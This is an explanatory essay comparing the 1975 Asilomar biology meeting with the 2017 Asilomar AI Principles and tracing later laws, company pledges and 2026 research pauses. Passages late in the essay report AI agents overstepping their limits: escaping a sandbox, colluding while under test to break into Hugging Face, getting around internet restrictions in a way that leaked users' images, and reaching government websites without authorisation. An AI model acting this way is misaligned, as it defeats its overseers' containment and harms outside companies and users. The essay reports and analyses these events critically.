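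The resolution describes the 3,923 other signatories as leaders in government, industry and academia. FLI calls them "others", and its page invites any visitor to add a name. The count of researchers is therefore more informative, though it does not show how many of them had read the principles as carefully as Weld had.

Alexander thought the conference did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued research on how to give AI the right goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed." His comment was about this research, not the principles themselves. Common knowledge means that people not only share an opinion but also know that the others share it, and know that the others know this too. The guests heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo on AI safety, and heard the audience applaud.

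One story from the conference suggests that some of the agreement existed before the meeting. A postdoctoral researcher had kept his interest in AI safety secret from his professor, then found that the professor was secretly working on it too. The public meeting revealed what people like these already thought, but it may also have made it harder for doubters to speak up. Neither Alexander's account nor the signature count can separate these two effects. Anonymous survey answers might have done so if FLI had asked about people's reasons and published the results.

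The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was open about the disagreements that came up afterwards. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to interviews with 15 researchers, including Weld and Lin, and invites readers to comment on the principles, whose text the participants had already settled.

### The 1975 and 2017 meetings compared

FLI held its meeting where the biologists had met in 1975 and named the principles after the place, but it did not present them as a continuation of the earlier meeting. Conn's page calls the event a "sequel" to the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. FLI did not mention recombinant DNA on that page, in its account of the drafting, on the page with the principles, or in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The organisers wrote in the newsletter that they hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals".

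The organisers certainly knew of the biologists' 1975 conference at Asilomar. Horvitz and Selman had chosen Asilomar in 2009 partly for its association with that conference, and Katja Grace, who had written MIRI's case study of it, attended in 2017. It is reasonable to infer that the organisers welcomed the association, but their own words do not support the claim that they set out to copy the 1975 procedure.

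| | 1975 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned experiment, and a technique that many laboratories could suddenly use | Growing public interest in AI and general progress in the field |
| Moratorium | In force since July 1974 | None |
| Participants' employers | Mainly universities and public research institutes, with some company representatives | Universities, non-profits and many of the leading AI companies |
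| Specificity | Four levels of containment, and a list of experiments to defer | 23 general principles |
| Approval | A show of hands on the whole text | A survey on each principle, with a 90 per cent threshold |
| Enforcement by a funder | NIH attached rules to its grants | None |

Six months after the AI meeting, David Baltimore called the 1975 conference a landmark because a group of scientists had grappled with their responsibility to society (*Asilomar*, talk slides, 2017). The 2017 meeting also meets that standard. It failed a stricter test in Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, which pointed out that the biologists had assigned risks to particular experiments, whereas AI researchers still needed to agree across the industry on which research was hazardous and how to limit it.

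The trigger and the moratorium largely explain this difference. The biologists had already identified the experiments that worried them, so they could discuss each kind in turn. The moratorium gave them a reason to finish, and so did the lawyers. Alexander Capron recalled in an interview with Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned that less well-informed and less sympathetic outsiders "would step in" if the scientists were not careful. FLI did not call for a pause in AI research until March 2023, six years after its conference.

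Blue and Hogan contrast the publicly funded scientists who led the 1975 conference with the wealthy people and institutions behind the AI meeting, all of whom, they write, had "vested financial interests in AI development." This is too sweeping, because four of the seven scientific organisers were listed with only university posts, and the sponsors included an academic centre and a philanthropic organisation. But the contrast is largely right about the people who would have had to obey any rules. Most of them depended on public grants in 1975, whereas in 2017 the people with the most advanced systems worked for companies that might have lost money under a strict rule.

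No professional body could have punished a breach of the principles, because anyone who can write code can work on AI, with or without a degree. Lin pointed out that lawyers, doctors and architects need particular training and a licence, which gives their professions a way to impose a code of ethics.

FLI could in theory have required its research grantees to follow the principles, as NIH did with its Guidelines. None of the 23 principles provides for this, and Google, Facebook and DeepMind did not need FLI's money.

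## What the AI principles changed, and what their critics say

Nobody enforced the Asilomar AI Principles, so they could change conduct only if people chose to follow them or lawmakers turned them into rules. The Future of Life Institute calls them "broadly recognized as formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts." People endorsed and cited the principles, but evidence that anyone acted differently because of them is much harder to find.

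### California's two resolutions

The most formal endorsement came from the California legislature. In April 2018, state Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215), which supported the 23 principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. He told Techwire that legislators had so far considered AI only in narrow ways, and that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles. According to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. The final text, the California State Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), was filed on 7 September.

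The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) describes the vote as the unanimous adoption of "legislation". The word is misleading, because a concurrent resolution only records the opinion of the two houses and does not go to the governor. This one created no duties, and FLI conceded in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations." Kiley hoped the endorsement would reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI, although the principles warn developers against racing.

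Josh Hoover, another Assembly member, introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96, in June 2023. The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 on 14 August as part of a consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial measures passed together without debate. The Senate sent it to a committee on 23 August but never voted on it, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, which is a mistake, since Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) also shows no Senate vote. That date is probably the end of the two-year session, when unfinished measures lapsed.

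California did adopt a different AI resolution that August, which LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) reproduces. The resolution committed the legislature to the principles in President Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which covered issues such as discrimination and privacy.

No organisation registered support for or opposition to ACR 96, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The committee's staff wrote that the measure did not deal specifically with the threat of human extinction, about which AI company leaders had issued a statement that May. Yet Principle 21, which the staff reproduced in full, calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Nobody stood to lose anything by the measure, so nobody had much reason to read the list closely, and two unanimous votes in the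 Assembly are weak evidence of conviction.

### The principles among other guidelines

Companies, governments and campaigners published dozens of similar lists in the late 2010s. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 of them. No principle appeared in every document, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and sorted their contents into eight themes.

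Both surveys include the Asilomar list, and Blue and Hogan cite the second one for their claim that the list set the agenda for later ones, but counting themes cannot establish that. Later authors may have used the same earlier reports from which FLI compiled its list, or thought of such general ideas themselves.

The resemblance is also incomplete. None of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination, and the word "fair" appears only in principle 2, in a research question about legal systems. The principles therefore offered no guideline against, for example, a hiring program that rejected women.

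### An experiment on codes of ethics

Published guidelines might still influence the people who read them. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, had recently revised its code for the first time since 1992. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios about issues such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when deciding what to do, and compared their answers with those of a control group. They found no statistically significant difference on any scenario for either students or professionals.

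With 168 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The situations were imaginary, so participants could not lose a job or a customer because of their answers. People who helped write a code and signed it in front of colleagues may also feel more bound by it than people who read one during a survey. But the ACM's code is longer and more specific than the Asilomar list, and it would be surprising if the vaguer document did better with the same readers. The experiment tested only one code and one set of scenarios, and repeating it with AI developers would be more informative than debating the result further.

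McNamara and colleagues also studied individuals' choices at work, whereas Principles 5 and 22, on race avoidance and recursive self-improvement, mostly concern choices that executives and boards make for a whole company.

### Individual signatures and company promises

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said in a 2018 announcement that "AI research leaders" at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. The signatories it named included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Elon Musk. All the signatories in the announcement are individuals, although Blue and Hogan write that organisations signed too. FLI lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as conference attendees, but that does not show that they signed, and the announcement names neither of them.

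A research leader who signs the principles makes a promise about their own conduct and perhaps about what they will argue for at work. The signature does not commit their employer, whose directors and investors may never have seen the principles. A company's conduct therefore shows whether a signatory kept the promise only if the signatory controls the company. Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, is the clearest example, whereas Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but Google owns it.

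Companies have also made promises in their own names. In its *Charter* (2018), OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. This goes much further than principle 5, though OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

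### Race avoidance in practice

The companies have to some extent cooperated on safety, as recommended in Principle 5. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share research and good practice. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, including some that embarrassed both companies.

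Principle 5 also asks developers not to cut corners on safety, and their record on this is worse. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI Slashes AI Model Safety Testing Time* (2025) that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but sometimes only days to examine later models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The principle is too vague to settle whether the shorter tests cut corners.

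xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public. It published a report the following month. Musk had signed a principle against skimping on safety, and he had both the authority and the money to delay the release.

Two companies have made their safety policies depend partly on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge for cases in which it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic Eases AI Safety Restrictions to Avoid Slowing Development* (2026). The companies can reasonably argue that a careful developer achieves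 little by stopping alone if a careless one takes its place. But every developer in a race lowers its standards by the same reasoning, and principle 5 was supposed to help them avoid this.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Principle 5 requires AI developers to cooperate, but many of them evidently no longer thought that voluntary cooperation would be enough.

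### AI systems that do AI research

Principle 22 requires strict controls on systems that improve themselves rapidly. In 2017 self-improvement was a subject for panel discussions. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported a small but literal example in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A programming agent built on its Gemini models had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1 per cent.

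*When AI Builds Itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, and a person may have decided what the code was for. In September Anthropic published a more direct measure of Claude's role in research, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the trend deserves more confidence than the exact figures.

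In *Research Acceleration*, OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI Just Hit a Milestone on the Road to Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

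None of these systems yet improves itself without people, so a company could argue that principle 22 does not apply. That argument is weaker than it was, because a company that announces a date for an automated AI researcher would struggle to claim that it designed its systems only for customers.

Some of the companies' own controls are more precise than anything in the principles. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set a "critical" threshold for self-improvement. A model could reach it by, among other ways, producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and can revise it, whereas a biologist in 1976 answered to NIH.

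It is less clear how strict the controls are in practice. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These agents were not redesigning themselves, but a company that could not keep agents isolated during a test has given little reason to trust the barriers around agents that do its research. OpenAI paused some of its work afterwards.

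The principles deserve neither credit for the controls nor blame for the failures. A company with customers, insurers and regulators has reasons to limit its systems whether or not anyone there signed the principles in 2017. Some companies have partly adopted the conduct the principles describe, but they seem to act much as they would if the principles had never existed.

### Laws and the White House accord

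By 1976, sixteen months after the biologists made their recommendations, NIH had turned them into binding conditions, because it already funded the research. The leading AI companies had no comparable funder, so legislatures had to write the rules, which took years.

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. It can face a fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

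California followed in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The frameworks must also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, so the law applies to research agents. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, based it on recommendations from an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

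Most of these duties appeared in an earlier form among the 23 principles. The laws also define who must act, set a deadline and impose a penalty. Those details would have lost votes under the 90 per cent rule.

The US federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The accord improves on the Asilomar principles because the company heads who signed it can commit their companies. An outsider can also check whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas no one can check compliance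 with most of the 23 principles. The government could come closest to the NIH Guidelines by making such terms a condition of its AI contracts.

### Calls for transparency and public debate

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whom FLI had invited to Puerto Rico in 2015 but not to Asilomar, raised one of the earliest objections. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he refused to sign because the list did not require developers to tell everyone what their advanced systems were for and how they worked. Principles 7 and 8 call for explanations only of harm and of court decisions, which Hibbard thought far too narrow because the effects of an advanced system might be too subtle for anyone to notice.

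He used the vagueness of the other principles to support his case. People disagree about human values and what a healthy society is, so someone has to interpret the principles that mention them. Without information about the systems, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to do this fairly. He expected companies to use talking machines, as constant companions, to influence what people bought and how they voted. Principle 12 would not help, because it gives people control over the data they generate but no information about what a company's AI is doing with it. By March 2026 FLI was itself helping Florida's state agencies to collect reports of harm from companion apps.

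Hibbard anticipated the objection that openness would help criminals. He cited Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software, to show that respectable companies also need watching. He also thought that algorithms gave a competitor little advantage without data, and that governments could detect dangerous projects by their use of processors and electricity. The idea of tracking computing resources still looks sound, since lawmakers now use the amount of computation to decide which models to regulate. His argument about data now looks weaker, because a developer that publishes a finished model gives away what the model learned from the data. Full disclosure of the "means" could therefore be dangerous. His case for disclosing a system's purpose does not depend on that argument, and the new laws still require only part of that disclosure.

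In *It's Time for Some Messy, Democratic Discussions About the Future of AI* (2017), Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University objected to how FLI had produced the list. They accepted the principles as a starting point but thought they were not inclusive enough. They wanted people to treat the principles as hypotheses and test them democratically.

California's legislature was the obvious place for such a test, but it passed the list without argument. The citizens' board in Cambridge had spent months on the NIH Guidelines before recommending stricter rules. The difference may have come less from the people involved than from the question each body faced. Cambridge had to decide whether Harvard could use a particular laboratory, whereas nobody needed California's approval for anything on FLI's list.

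### Blue and Hogan's three charges

Gwendolyn Blue of the University of Calgary and Mél Hogan of Queen's University made the fullest case against the principles. They argue that FLI used the Asilomar model to promote longtermism, to restrict public engagement and to entrench the AI industry's control over its own regulation. Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, above all by preventing catastrophes that would end humanity.

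As evidence for the first charge, the critics cite FLI's stated concern with existential risk, speakers such as Nick Bostrom and Musk, and the contrast with 1975, when scientists discussed hazards they understood. They argue that talk of superintelligence distracts from harms AI already causes, including surveillance, racism, sexism and environmental damage, and from the companies that profit.

Blue and Hogan are right about some of these omissions, since no principle mentions racism, sexism or the environment. But only five of the 23 principles belong to the longer-term group, and others deal with privacy, courts and the sharing of wealth. People can also worry about catastrophe without being longtermists, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill people alive now. Blue and Hogan weaken this part of their case by attributing effective altruism to Bostrom and describing it as the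 belief that creating wealth is the best way to promote the public good. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways of helping others, and its founders are better known for urging people to give money away.

Later evidence counts against their claim about distraction. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which they considered more pressing throughout. This answers the charge about public opinion, but legislators' attention and donors' money are more limited, and catastrophic risk could still draw them away from other subjects.

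Blue and Hogan are largely right about public engagement, since only invited guests had a say in the list, but they misread some of the evidence. They describe the conference as largely concerned with technological innovation, the inevitability of superintelligence and "ways to circumvent regulation", but the session on law that they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties "to keep pace with AI". They also object that policy-makers are expected to cooperate with industry under principles 3 and 4. Principle 3 is only a call for "constructive and healthy exchange" with policy-makers, and principle 4 concerns cooperation among researchers and developers.

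Blue and Hogan support the charge of industry control by citing the number of wealthy people and technology companies involved, and Paul Berg's warning about research dominated by corporate scientists. Their best example is the departure of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who then headed Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had not met the company's standard for publication. Blue and Hogan do not point out that Dean had signed the AI principles, which call for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers.

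The principles did not protect a critic inside the industry in this case, but one case at one company does not show that they strengthened the industry.

### FLI's support for legislation

FLI defends its method in general terms, saying that meetings of experts from industry and academia "can significantly improve common understanding". Its later campaigns better answer the charge that it wanted to leave regulation to the companies. Blue and Hogan read its 2023 letter calling for a pause as assuming that the industry would stay in charge. But in that letter FLI also called for new regulatory authorities, audits and legal liability for harm, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one.

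That October, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the youth organisation Encode Justice asked for three specific US policies in an open letter whose title called for AI licensing. In 2024, FLI supported a California safety bill for large AI models, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and Newsom vetoed. In June 2025, FLI campaigned against a federal block on AI safeguards, which it described as a "Big Tech attempt" to undermine them. FLI co-founder Max Tegmark said in February 2026 that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

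An organisation that wanted to protect the industry from regulation would hardly have done all this, and much of the record was already available when Blue and Hogan published their paper in 2024. But the principles may still have helped the companies, whatever FLI intended. Kiley recommended them to his colleagues partly because of the companies' names, when California had no law requiring those companies to follow any of the 23 principles.

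FLI also pays more attention to public opinion than it did in 2017. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which FLI says has more than 106,000 signatures, calls for a ban until there is both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Under Principle 23, superintelligence had only to serve everyone's benefit. FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that over eight in ten of the 1,004 likely US voters the institute surveyed in February 2026 backed human oversight of AI. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements and could not propose a principle or argue over the wording, as the guests at Asilomar had done over lunch.

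## Pauses on research: 1974, 2023 and 2026

In 1974, biologists halted some of their experiments before they wrote any rules. AI researchers agreed on principles in 2017, six years before FLI asked for a halt.

A moratorium is an agreement across a field, unlike one laboratory's decision to stop. When Paul Berg postponed his SV40 experiment in 1971, he bound only his own group, and by early 1974 other scientists were planning similar work. In 2023 FLI asked for something closer to a moratorium, but the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 each bound only the company that made it.

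### How the 1974 moratorium held

By Clark's account, only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments, but the number was growing. Fredrickson writes that about 50 molecular biologists from 12 countries attended a workshop on DNA-cutting enzymes in Basel in September 1972, and spent an evening discussing how to use the enzymes to make hybrid DNA. The people most likely to do the work already met regularly, and several of those best placed to do it, including Berg, Cohen and Boyer, signed the letter asking for the halt.

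Public bodies paid for much of the research. NIH and the National Science Foundation supported American laboratories, NIH also gave grants to the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and the Medical Research Council funded most of the leading British groups. The moratorium letter did not threaten anyone's grant. But NIH relied on other scientists to judge applications, so a researcher who defied the leaders of the field might have had to explain that decision to them when next applying for a grant.

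The moratorium was narrow enough to let most molecular biologists keep working. The letter described recent experiments that had put toad DNA into *E. coli* and joined fruit-fly DNA to bacterial vectors. Scientists could continue both, because neither was one of the two types of experiment the letter deferred. A researcher could usually tell from the source of the DNA whether the moratorium covered an experiment. Ephraim Anderson was an exception, because *Nature* had dropped a word from its version of the letter, which made it look as if the signers had banned his long-standing research.

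The letter set no end date, but by September 1974 the organisers had a nearly complete programme for the meeting at Asilomar, so scientists who had paused their research could expect a decision within months. In November the plasmid working group began a long analysis that the NIH committee later used as a template. The animal virus group misunderstood the schedule, arrived at Asilomar without a draft and wrote one the night before the conference opened.

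The best direct evidence of compliance comes from Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama. A month after the letter came out, he sent its signers a 16-page memorandum, with copies to hundreds of other biologists. He promised to stop the Type 1 experiments he was already doing and not to begin any of Type 2, and he argued for tightening some of the restrictions. At Asilomar, Watson demanded an end to the moratorium, which also suggests that he considered it still in force.

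The National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed. That may be true, but no inspectors visited the laboratories, so the claim rests on the lack of known breaches. Even after NIH attached rules to its grants, breaches could go unnoticed for a while. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified while trying to clone the rat insulin gene. *Science* reported the breach that September.

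But a secret breach would have brought scientists little reward in 1974. They competed to be first, and Fredrickson explains that they could claim priority for a discovery only by publishing a full report that others could check. Anyone who broke the moratorium to get ahead would therefore have had to reveal the breach. An AI company can profit from a more capable model without telling anyone how or when it trained the model.

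### FLI's letter of March 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. The developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

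The letter cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar AI Principles, as Blue and Hogan report, and quoted principle 20, which calls for care and resources in proportion to the change advanced AI could bring. FLI complained that nobody was planning on that scale. This was a fair use of the principle, but the signatures of 2017 had settled little, because a researcher could agree that AI needed proportionate care and still think a pause was a bad way to provide it. FLI's examples of technologies that society had already paused included human cloning and inherited changes to human genes, but not recombinant DNA.

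More than 30,000 people eventually signed the 2023 pause letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year, also signed. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran the leading laboratories, did not sign it.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April 2023 Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Nobody outside the company could check this, but if it was true, OpenAI may have done part of what FLI asked without agreeing to it. In May Google said it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most of the tests it had used.

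FLI supported its claims about risk by citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper over which Timnit Gebru had left Google. Within days Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a statement against the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for machine-made content. But they thought FLI was drawing attention to imaginary digital minds and away from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted laws that forced companies to disclose their training data and held them responsible for what their systems produced.

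In reply, Max Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said that by citing a paper, FLI claimed only that its authors supported the sentence in question, not the whole letter. His reply dealt with the citation better than with the objection. A halt to larger models would have left GPT-4 and its competitors in use, so the regulation FLI separately requested would have had to address any harm they were doing.

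In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei gave a different reason for having rejected a pause in 2023. He wrote that it "made little sense" then because researchers could not have used the time well. In his view, the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The biologists who paused in 1974 had a similar problem, since they had stopped the experiments most likely to show whether the danger was real. They still used seven months to collect what specialists already knew and to plan weaker bacteria. FLI's proposed protocols might have been crude, but developers would have had them before more capable models arrived.

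### Company pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

By 2026 the companies had a practical reason to stop some of their work, because their systems had escaped control during tests and training. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause was narrower than the headline suggests. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

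Anthropic described similar measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused the training environments it considered riskier.

OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news report, says that before the pause an agent in training had found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images, and that agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

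OpenAI continued to release models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It had, however, postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public. Staff were discussing whether to keep such models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced a general halt.

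These pauses responded to particular failures, and a company has good reason to fix a failure whatever its rivals do. OpenAI could stop an agent from breaking into another company without knowing Google's plans. A company that slows down because the whole field is moving too fast gains much less by acting alone, since its competitors can carry on.

Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning in February 2026, when it stopped pledging to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead. The new policy therefore offers the least assurance of a pause when the race is closest, which is when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

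### The calls to slow the whole industry

More than 1,200 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter to the US government. They wanted the ability to slow AI development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate halt. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that an effective slowdown, if possible, "would likely be a good thing."

Amodei, one of the signers, borrowed the letter's phrase for his September essay. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and progress had become much faster since about the summer. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, which he thought would have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over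 the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with resident supervisors. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help, because the law makes some coordination between competitors difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

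Altman had already talked to his staff about a joint pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that he had discussed coordinating one with rival laboratories. The same week, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because its new model was using so much computing power. After Amodei's essay, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

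Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives made AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has something to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter also led their field, but the halt applied to their own experiments from the day they published the letter.

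Anthropic later accepted some cost of that kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, less than two weeks after the share sale, lists the company's voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to security and alignment work, not to any incident. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

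Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits were great and that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a pause by one country, but does not apply to a pause that includes those states. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined.

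OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, but according to Webtekno they proposed no way to enforce this.

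### The conditions in each case

| Condition | 1974 moratorium | FLI's 2023 letter | Company pauses of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | A small number of laboratories in several countries | Every developer able to surpass GPT-4 | One company at a time |
| Work halted | Two listed types of experiment | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Training runs, tests or environments that the company chose |
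| End point | Better knowledge or safeguards, with a meeting planned for early 1975 | At least six months | A set delay, or the company's own judgement |
| Verification | No inspectors, but scientists had to publish to get credit | Requested, with no named inspector | Little at first; outside evaluators at Anthropic from October |
| Gain from defecting | Priority for a discovery, possibly a patent | Customers, investment and a technical lead | The same, for any rival that carries on |
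| Funder or state | Public funders, which had not ordered the halt | No government imposed one | No government imposed one |

The direct cause of the 2023 letter's failure was that the people who controlled the work had not agreed to stop, whereas in 1974 several of their counterparts wrote the request. The 2023 letter's vague threshold and lack of an inspector did not decide the outcome, because no leading developer tried to comply. Nor did the letter fail for lack of an end date, since FLI asked for six months, which was more definite than anything in the 1974 moratorium letter.

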